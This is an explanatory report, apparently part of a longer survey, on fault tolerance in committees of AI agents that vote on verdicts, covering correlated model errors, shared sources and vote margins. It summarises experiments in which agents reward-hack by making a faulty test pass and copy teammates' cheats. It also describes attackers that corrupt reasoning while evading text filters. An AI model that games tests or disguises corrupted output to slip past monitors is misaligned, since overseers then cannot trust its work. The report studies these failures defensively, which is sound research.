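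### How often different models make the same mistake

In the largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

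Errors are dangerous to a committee when they fall on the same answer, because they all add votes to one rival. In an extreme example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question in its benchmark picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Researchers often summarize shared errors as an *effective number of voters*. If the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the effective number is

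n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of voters is n when the correlation ρ is 0 and one when it is 1. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand agents with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about ten independent voters.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared failures among nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models, including more recent ones, to choose the better of two responses.

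| Study | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choice of response | the same nine | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | six frontier models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
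| Hossain and colleagues | six frontier and five small open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right on 91–93% of the pairs. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Kohli also reports how many judges failed together, which is more useful for choosing a fault bound. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Since that is 5.1% of pairs, an operator who wanted the number of wrong judges to exceed the fault bound on at most 5% of pairs would have to assume that the entire panel can be wrong. On 29 of the 51 pairs, all nine judges chose the same wrong label, which gave it a margin of nine.

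Kohli deliberately included some hard cases, sentence pairs on which human annotators disagreed, and took the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct label. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered the effective number on the full set, from 2.2 to 1.9.

Committees often run several copies of one model, as the climate committee did, and the copies may differ even less. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using different prompts does not necessarily reduce shared errors. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style.

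### Why the effective number cannot replace f

The effective number describes how much the share of wrong votes varies from round to round, so it cannot replace the number of agents in the classical formulas. For example, an effective number of two does not imply that a committee cannot tolerate any faults. Committees with the same effective number can have very different chances of exceeding f.

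For example, the earlier committee, in which a shared cause makes all ten agents fail in 1% of rounds, has an error correlation of about 0.19. Suppose that in a second committee, four randomly chosen agents fail together in 8.7% of rounds and one agent fails alone in another 15.2%. As in the first committee, each agent fails 5% of the time and the error correlation is about 0.19. However, more than two agents fail in 1.6% of rounds in the first committee and in 8.7% in the second. If ten agents could tolerate four failures, setting f = 4 would cover every failure in the second committee, but not the rounds in which the shared cause makes all ten agents fail in the first.

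Enlarging the committee doesn't solve the problem either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each agent's error as a mixture of shared and individual noise. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and half the variance is shared, the majority is wrong on 1% of questions however many agents vote. Under the same assumptions, there are about 7% of questions on which more than a fifth of a very large committee is wrong. If errors were independent, both percentages would approach zero as the committee grew.

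### Documents and tools that several agents share

Agents can also fail together because they read the same faulty source. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, count the causes of failure instead of the agents. For any voting rule, their measure is the smallest number of faulty sources that could reach enough agents to approve an action. If approval takes three of five votes and three reviewers read the same outdated monitoring data, that number is one.

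He and Yu prove that adding reviewers cannot raise this number while the required number of votes stays the same. Using different models does not raise it either if they all read the same source. Three copies of one model with separate sources are better protected against a bad document than three different models that share a source, though any flaw in the model can still affect all three copies. They support the theory with proofs and simulations, and provide 120 tasks on which others can test real models.

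The same counting works for margins. If ten agents read from five sources, two agents per source, one corrupted source can affect two votes. The other eight can still win 8–2, and their margin of six is well above the two votes at risk. If four agents share a source, the committee must allow for four bad votes. The other six can then win by at most 6–4, a margin of two, which is not enough. In the climate committee, every agent received the same passages of evidence, so one misleading passage could have affected all ten.

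An operator can list what an attacker could corrupt, such as a document collection, a search tool or a model provider, and count how many agents depend on each. To tolerate the failure of any one of these, the allowance for bad votes must be at least the largest count. This method requires a complete list of dependencies, which operators may not have, since two separate services can draw on the same database.

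### Cheating that spreads between agents

A fixed f also assumes that misconduct stays within a limited group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on how it spreads, using 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task that was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

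Seven percent of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code cheated as well. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came before the system had accepted any cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no label, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

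Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw six neighbors' latest code, without labels. In the networks where honest agents gave no warning, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In a committee of ten whose agents each cheat independently 7% of the time, more than two would cheat in about 2.8% of rounds. But if a shared record showed one accepted cheat and the other nine agents responded as Vaid's did, between eight and nine of them would also cheat on average. A fault bound based on agents tested alone would then be far too low.

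These rates probably do not carry over directly to committees that judge claims. Vaid's agents had a faulty test to pass and a teammate's working method to copy, but an agent casting a sealed vote has neither. The habit also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues had found an earlier Claude model far more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats.

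Xu, Ounis and colleagues note that malicious instructions can also pass from one agent to another. Sealing the votes until everyone has submitted closes one route for misconduct, but agents may still share a memory or a record of past rounds. An operator who keeps such a record has to choose f based on tests in which the agents can read it.

### Mixing vendors and reviewing roles

Using models from several vendors limits how many agents an attacker can control by compromising one model. If no vendor supplies more than f agents, a single compromised model accounts for at most f faulty agents. With ten agents and f = 2, this requires at least five vendors. The same arrangement helps against an attack that works on only one vendor's model.

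Using models from different companies does much less to reduce shared honest mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models.

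Errors overlapped less when strong and weak models were mixed. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07. But the weaker models made more mistakes, and the mixed panel of eleven had a less accurate majority than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) combines several remedies in a system that reviews changes to cloud infrastructure before they take effect. The system chooses reviewers from different model families and gives them roles such as security auditor or database administrator. It excludes pairs whose past errors are too strongly correlated and requires more approval for riskier changes. Some roles have a veto. A separate gate checks the signatures and the choice of reviewers before allowing the change.

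He and Yu tested the system on simulated changes with known labels. The main results cover 120 unsafe changes, each reviewed five times, and 250 safe ones:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Several copies of one model did no better at stopping unsafe changes than an agent reviewing its own work. But the copies all ran on a small, fast model, while the full system also used two frontier models, so the drop in unsafe approvals from 21.0% to 0.3% does not measure the effect of diversity alone. Removing the diversity requirements from the full system raised unsafe approvals to 6.9%, and replacing the specialized roles with generic ones raised them to 14.8%. The roles also determined which data each reviewer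 received, which may be why they mattered more than prompt styles did for Hossain and colleagues.

He and Yu then resampled the reviewers' results to simulate stronger correlations. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. The 0.8% figure may be more realistic for a panel of frontier models, given the correlations in the table above. All the scenarios came from templates, so real changes could produce different results.

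The system is also less suited to a committee that chooses among verdicts. It makes sense to let one specialist block a change, because refusing a change is usually safe. None of the verdicts "support", "refute" and "insufficient evidence" is a safe default in this way, and a veto would let a single compromised agent force an abort even when every other agent agreed.

### What a larger allowance costs

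An operator who doubts that f = 2 is enough can require a wider margin. The table shows the effect for ten agents that each fail 5% of the time, first independently and then with the 1% shared cause. The last column estimates how often the committee would still commit. This estimate assumes two possible verdicts, two attackers who always vote for the runner-up, and eight honest agents who each choose the likelier verdict with 90% probability.

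| Bad agents allowed for (f + e) | Exceeded, independent failures | Exceeded, with a shared cause | Rounds that commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 1.0% | 43% |

Allowing for three bad agents instead of two loses no commits when ten votes are divided between two verdicts. The margin is then always even, so a margin above 2 and a margin above 3 both mean at least 4. With a third verdict, the stricter rule loses some rounds, such as 6–3–1. Allowing for a fourth bad agent cuts commits almost in half and hardly reduces the risk when a shared cause is present. At most three of the bad agents in a committee of ten can be Byzantine, because exact agreement still requires n ≥ 3f + 1, and any other bad agents must follow the protocol.

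The recorded climate votes allow a rough check. The honest agents were unanimous on 40% of claims, and on those claims two opponents could reduce the margin only to six. An allowance of three, four or five would therefore have kept at least those rounds. An allowance of two kept 64% of rounds against the rushing attackers. With an allowance of six, two attackers could have blocked every round.

For a committee like this one, allowing for three bad agents is probably worthwhile if a wrong verdict would do serious harm. Beyond that, separating the agents' sources would likely help more than widening the margin. A wider margin mostly rejects rounds in which the agents disagree, but a shared failure tends to make them agree. The 29 sentence pairs on which Kohli's judges all chose the same wrong label would have passed any margin check that a panel of nine can pass. To find such failures, Hossain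 and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

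## Comparisons with known answers: whether the honest plurality is right

Every claim in the climate dataset has a reference label. In the recorded rounds, the honest agents' plurality differed from that label on 14 of the 50 claims (28%, with an exact 95% interval of about 16% to 42%). The certified vote with a minimum lead of 1 matched the honest plurality whenever it committed, but Xu and Ounis report that it disagreed with the label at a rate of 0.20 with static attackers and 0.22 with rushing ones.

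Those rates are shares of all fifty rounds, not only of the rounds that committed. The rate of 0.20 fits either reading, since it could be ten of fifty or, after rounding, nine of 44, but the figures for the original protocol fit only the first. With static attackers, that protocol disagreed with the label in 27.0% of the 37 rounds that it committed with a summary of the reasoning (ten rounds) and in 12.5% of the eight that it committed on the verdict alone (one round). The paper gives its overall rate as 0.22, which is eleven of fifty; eleven of 45 would be 0.24.

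With static attackers, the certified vote therefore published ten verdicts that contradicted the label, and with rushing attackers it published eleven. For someone who sees only published verdicts, the relevant rates are 10 of 44 (23%) and 11 of 46 (24%).

The other four static and three rushing disagreements were on claims where the committee aborted. There were only six static and four rushing aborts, so most aborts prevented an error by the dataset's standard. Close votes may therefore be a warning sign, although ten aborts on largely the same claims are weak evidence. A wide margin did not guarantee a correct verdict. Only eight of the 44 static commits had a margin of 1 or 2, so at least two of the ten static errors met the strict requirement of a margin of at least 3.

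Two other results show that agreement with the honest agents is only loosely connected to agreement with the labels. The confidence-weighted vote differed from the honest plurality on six claims in each mode, but both were wrong by the label on 14 claims. Similar reasoning didn't indicate a correct verdict either, given the rates of 27.0% and 12.5% above. The lower rate comes from only eight rounds, so the difference could easily be chance. The protocol also used its fallback only on rounds that had failed the test of reasoning.

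### Whether the labels are right

Xu and Ounis say that the two standards diverge when a label goes beyond what the visible evidence supports, and they treat the mismatch with labels as a measure of the dataset's quality. Their explanation is plausible for some claims. Suppose a claim about sea level is true and has the label "support", but the passages given to the agents discuss only air temperature. An agent that judges the claim from those passages should answer "insufficient evidence", which will count as wrong because it doesn't match the label.

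But the paper reports no review of the 14 claims, so nobody can tell how many of the disagreements come from errors in the dataset. A misreading shared by all eight honest agents would produce the same figures. It would take little work to have people judge the 14 claims again, seeing only those passages and not the labels.

### Votes as noisy signals of the truth

The margin theorem makes no assumption about whether honest agents are right. To say anything about correctness from votes alone, one has to assume how votes relate to the truth. The oldest such model is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It supposes that a question has two possible answers and that each of n voters, with n odd, independently chooses the correct one with probability p. The majority is then correct with probability

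P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j voters are right. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0. Nine voters with p = 0.8 are right 98% of the time as a group, while nine with p = 0.4 are right only 27% of the time.

Independence matters as much as the value of p. The theorem requires zero correlation between errors, but measured correlations between language models are often around 0.4, even for models from different companies.

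### Stopping when one answer leads by k

A committee can keep collecting votes until one answer has k more than any other, whereas Condorcet's jury has a fixed size. This rule saves votes on easy questions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a system called MAKER.

The chance of a correct result is easy to derive when there are only two possible answers. Suppose each vote is independently correct with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p.

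1. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k correct ones, and its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏqʲ.
2. Reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is pʲqʲ⁺ᵏ.
3. The original sequence is (p/q)ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one, whatever j is. Every sequence has such a partner, so a correct result is (p/q)ᵏ times as likely as a wrong one.
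4. One answer eventually gets k ahead with probability 1, so the two chances add up to 1. The chance of a correct result is therefore

P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + qᵏ).

For p = 0.9 and k = 3, a correct result is 9³ = 729 times as likely as a wrong one, so P = 729/730, or 99.86%. Voting ends after k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1) votes on average, about 3.7 here. A majority vote among five such voters always uses five votes and is right 99.1% of the time.

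Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each vote on a move came from a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which received the position of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy. Software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. With k = 3, the system made every move correctly.

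At an error rate of one in a thousand, single answers would have produced about a thousand wrong moves over the whole puzzle. Under the formula, k = 2 would reduce that to about one wrong move, and k = 3 would leave about a 0.1% chance of any wrong move.

That calculation assumes every move is equally hard. In an early check, two runs on 10,000 sampled moves had no errors in common. The full run was less uniform, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Before the software discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain.

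The accuracy p has to be above one half on each question, so a high average is not enough. Suppose that on one move in 10,000, the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The puzzle has about 105 such moves, and a vote with k = 3 gets 77% of them wrong. Raising k to 5 increases this to 88%.

The 14 disputed climate claims may be questions of this sort. If their labels are right, the model's most common answer to each was usually wrong, and more votes from the same model would only have widened the wrong verdict's lead. The puzzle also came with a correct strategy, whereas an agent judging a claim has to decide for itself what the evidence shows.

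### A lead against chance and a lead against attackers

In the two-answer model, the strength of the evidence depends only on the lead. If both answers were equally likely before the vote, a lead of m makes the winner (p/q)ᵐ times as likely to be right as wrong, so a 6–3 vote and a 53–50 vote are equally good evidence. The lead required by the margin theorem also doesn't depend on the committee's size.

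When members make independent mistakes, each vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is correct by p/q, so even a lead of 1 is informative, but no lead is conclusive. With f attackers, by contrast, a lead of at least f + 1 guarantees that the winner has the most honest support, and a smaller lead guarantees nothing.

The two can be combined. If f of the votes may be hostile, the honest lead is at least m − f, so the odds that the winner is right are at least (p/q)ᵐ⁻ᶠ. This assumes that the attackers know nothing about the correct answer beyond what the honest votes reveal. For honest agents that are each right 80% of the time, the chances are as follows:

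| Lead | Winner is right, no attackers | Smallest honest lead, f = 2 | Winner is right, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | −1 | at least 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 0 | at least 50% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1 | at least 80% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 2 | at least 94% |

A lead of 3 votes guarantees that the honest agents favored the winner, but in the worst case it is no better evidence of the truth than one honest vote.

Attackers do more damage when the committee stops early, because they can vote first. With p = 0.9 and k = 3, two hostile votes leave the wrong answer one vote short of winning, and the error rate rises from 0.14% to about 11%. The result still satisfies the margin theorem, since a lead of 3 is above f = 2, but the honest plurality may consist of a single mistaken agent.

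A designer can restore the original protection by requiring a lead of f + k. The wrong answer then wins only if it gets k votes ahead among the honest votes at some point. If honest mistakes are independent, the chance of that is at most (q/p)ᵏ, even with unlimited voting. In the example, a required lead of 5 again limits the error rate to about 0.14%, no matter when the attackers vote.

### Systems that treat errors as noise

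*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor Lyzr, relies heavily on independence. Its system splits a task into small actions, has five agents attempt each one, and groups answers with similar meanings. If the largest group has at least 60% of the answers, a language model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise the system adds agents, up to 13 in total. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million, which the paper says the system meets with agents that are each wrong 5% of the time.

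The paper treats model errors as crashes, because they are not malicious, and concludes that 2f + 1 agents can tolerate f errors instead of the 3f + 1 that Byzantine faults require. But an agent that returns a wrong answer has not crashed, because its answer still counts as a vote. The bound of 2f + 1 holds instead because one trusted program counts the votes, so the agents don't have to agree on a list. If the other f + 1 agents all give the correct answer, they outvote the f wrong ones, even if the wrong answers are deliberate.

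The reported defect rates appear to be calculated, not measured. Patel and colleagues state in an appendix that the rates follow from the binomial formula, which is Condorcet's sum applied to errors, and they do not say how many actions, if any, they tested. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 actions with known answers and no failures. The reported rates also do not match the formula, which gives about 1.0 defect per million for 13 agents, not 3.4, and about 33 for nine agents, not 80.

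A larger problem is that the stopping rule, as specified, would never add agents when an action has two possible answers, because one of them always gets at least three of five votes, which meets the 60% threshold. The error rate would then stay at about 1,160 per million. According to the text elsewhere, a 3–2 split does bring in more agents. Even then, a wrong answer would get four or five of the first five votes about 30 times per million, and the system would accept it immediately.

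Correlated errors would do far more harm. The paper's own bound on the error rate with correlation ρ is

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρp.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.08 between different model families. With p = 0.05, the second term of the bound alone is then 0.004, or 4,000 defects per million. At the correlation of about 0.4 measured elsewhere between leading models, that term is 20,000 per million. The paper still concludes that 11 agents can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but its formula for this limit has the wrong numerator. When solved correctly, the bound allows no correlation with 11 agents and only about 0.00005 with 13.

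Other designs allow for some arbitrary errors among the noisy ones. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, ICML 2026) examines panels of language models that give numerical scores to other models' outputs. It treats sycophancy, needless refusals and similar failures as Byzantine faults. Its contamination model draws each score from the normal distribution of scores with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε.

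One corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average by any amount. If three judges give 7, 8 and 8 and a fourth gives 1,000, the mean is about 256, while the median is still 8. RoPoLL uses a robust estimate of the mean, which tolerates corruption of up to half the panel. Acharya and colleagues tested 13 judges on three benchmarks. Under some attacks, the typical error was between ten and a thousand times smaller than with a plain average. With 30% corruption, a panel of three small judges did better than the best single judge, which had almost 18 times as many parameters as the three combined.

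The largest gains probably depend on extreme scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, one judge among ten can move the average by at most 0.9. Some of the reference scores also came from GPT-4, so part of the measured accuracy is agreement with another model. A contamination rate limits failures only on average, so it is not a fault bound.

*Proximal Byzantine Agreement*, by Shadmon and Arden (DISC, a distributed-computing conference, 2025), defines *Stochastic Byzantine Agreement* as a problem in which a random process generates a true value and every honest machine observes it with random error. Byzantine machines may report anything. The setting is sensor data such as temperatures or positions.

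Their protocol looks for the group of reports that fits together best:

1. Each machine collects at least s + f reports, where s is at least 2f + 1.
2. For every group of s reports, it finds the geometric median.
3. It scores how likely that point is to be the true value, given the reports in the group.
4. It outputs the point with the highest score, along with a region around it.

The machines don't exchange further messages to bring their outputs together, because this could make the outputs less accurate. If messages can be late, the protocol needs at least 4f + 1 machines, or nine for f = 2. In simulations with one Byzantine machine and symmetric data, the protocol was about as accurate with five reports as an older method was with 13.

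The region shows how uncertain the output is, but Shadmon and Arden prove only that it contains the geometric median of the honest reports. If every sensor reads two degrees too high, the region can miss the true temperature. Their simulations avoided this problem by using errors that averaged out to zero. The method also needs distances between values, and there is no natural distance between "refute" and "insufficient evidence".

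### Correct votes with corrupted reasons

A committee can also publish the right verdict with the wrong reasoning. In the climate experiments, the attackers always aimed for a verdict other than the honest plurality. Xu and Ounis later realized that this left their test of reasoning almost unused, because it applies only to submissions that voted for the winner. They therefore built attackers that vote with the honest plurality and cite real evidence but corrupt the explanation.

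The attackers used two methods. A *scope shift* quietly changes how much the conclusion covers, for example by turning "in some regions" into "everywhere". A *reasoning substitution* replaces the argument with one the evidence doesn't support. Each method had a plain version and an evasive one, in which the attacker also imitated the honest agents' vocabulary, sentence structure, length and confidence.

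The pilot used ten tasks, with 40 attacks and 80 honest submissions. Under both the plain and the evasive attacks, the protocol committed a result on all ten tasks, and every result included corrupted reasoning. All the scope shifts entered the core of similar submissions, as did 70% of the plain reasoning substitutions and 80% of the evasive ones. A certified vote that ignored the reasoning did no worse than the protocol.

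The attacks were not trivial. GPT-4o scored how well the evidence supported each submission, without knowing which agents were hostile. It gave a score of 4 or less out of 10 to 32% of the attacks and 2% of the honest submissions.

The paper reports a mismatch rate of 1 for these rounds, which must be a slip. The attackers added their votes to the verdict that most honest agents had already chosen, so the committed verdict could not differ from it.

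No vote margin can detect this attack, because the margin depends only on the labels, not on whether the reasons are sound. The attack even makes the vote look safer. If the honest agents split 5–3 and both attackers join the majority, the count is 7–3 and the margin rises from 2 to 4. The margin theorem remains true, but it does not cover the explanation published with the verdict.

### Filters that examine the text

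Xu and Ounis tried five ways to tell these attacks from honest submissions. The table gives the range of results across the attack types. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The next column shows how many attacks each filter caught when allowed to flag 5% of honest submissions.

| Filter | AUROC | Attacks caught | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between encoder outputs | 0.62–0.74 | 0–8% | 200 |
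| Overlap in words | 0.87–0.98 | 38–80% | 200 |
| Overlap in cited evidence | 0.55–0.61 | 0% | 200 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.78–0.88 | 10–50% | 40 |
| Model that detects contradictions | 0.65 | 5–25% | 40 |

The paper is inconsistent about its sample sizes. The abstract and results table give 50 tasks, 200 attacks and 400 honest submissions for the filters in the first three rows. The limitations and conclusions sections give ten tasks, 40 attacks and 80 honest submissions for the same comparison, and describe a study of at least fifty tasks as the next step. The word filter's advantage over the encoder on reasoning substitutions is also given as 0.14 to 0.17 in the text but about 0.24 in the table. Most likely the authors enlarged the experiment and did not update every passage. The word filter's lead is large in both versions, but its exact size is uncertain.

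For each submission, the successful filter lists the words that appear in more than half of the other submissions. It then divides the number of words the submission shares with that list by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the list has 20 words and the submission has 25, of which 15 are shared, the result is 15/30 = 0.5. A low result marks the submission as suspicious.

The filter would still leave many rounds corrupted. If it catches each attacker independently, at least one of two attackers gets through in 36% of rounds in the best case and 86% in the worst. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also flag at least one of eight honest agents in about a third of rounds.

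An attacker that knows how the filter works could probably do much better. "Warming drives the release of carbon dioxide" and "the release of carbon dioxide drives warming" contain the same words, so the filter treats them as identical. Xu and Ounis acknowledge this weakness but did not test it. The filter also favors conformity, so it would flag an honest agent that noticed something the others missed and pass a mistake they all shared.

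The encoder failed because honest explanations vary so much. In the pilot, one honest submission in ten was more than 57 degrees from the center of the honest group, while typical attacks were 33 to 49 degrees away. Any limit wide enough to keep 90% of the honest submissions would admit most of the attacks. A stricter limit didn't help, because the protocol then fell back on the plain vote and certified the winning group without filtering. Xu and Ounis conclude that no filter can work on free-form explanations from such agents. That goes too far, because their own word filter separated honest submissions from attacks well.

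They also tried replacing free explanations with answers of at most six words on eight tasks. This made the honest submissions almost identical, while the attacks stayed about as far from them as before. But such short answers contain hardly any reasoning to certify, and comparing the strings directly would work almost as well. The word filter caught fewer attacks with the short answers, 50% instead of 81%, although each percentage is based on only 16 attacks.

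For now, if readers need only the verdict, the committee would do better to certify the verdict alone. If readers also rely on the reasons, someone has to check those against the evidence, however wide the vote margin was.
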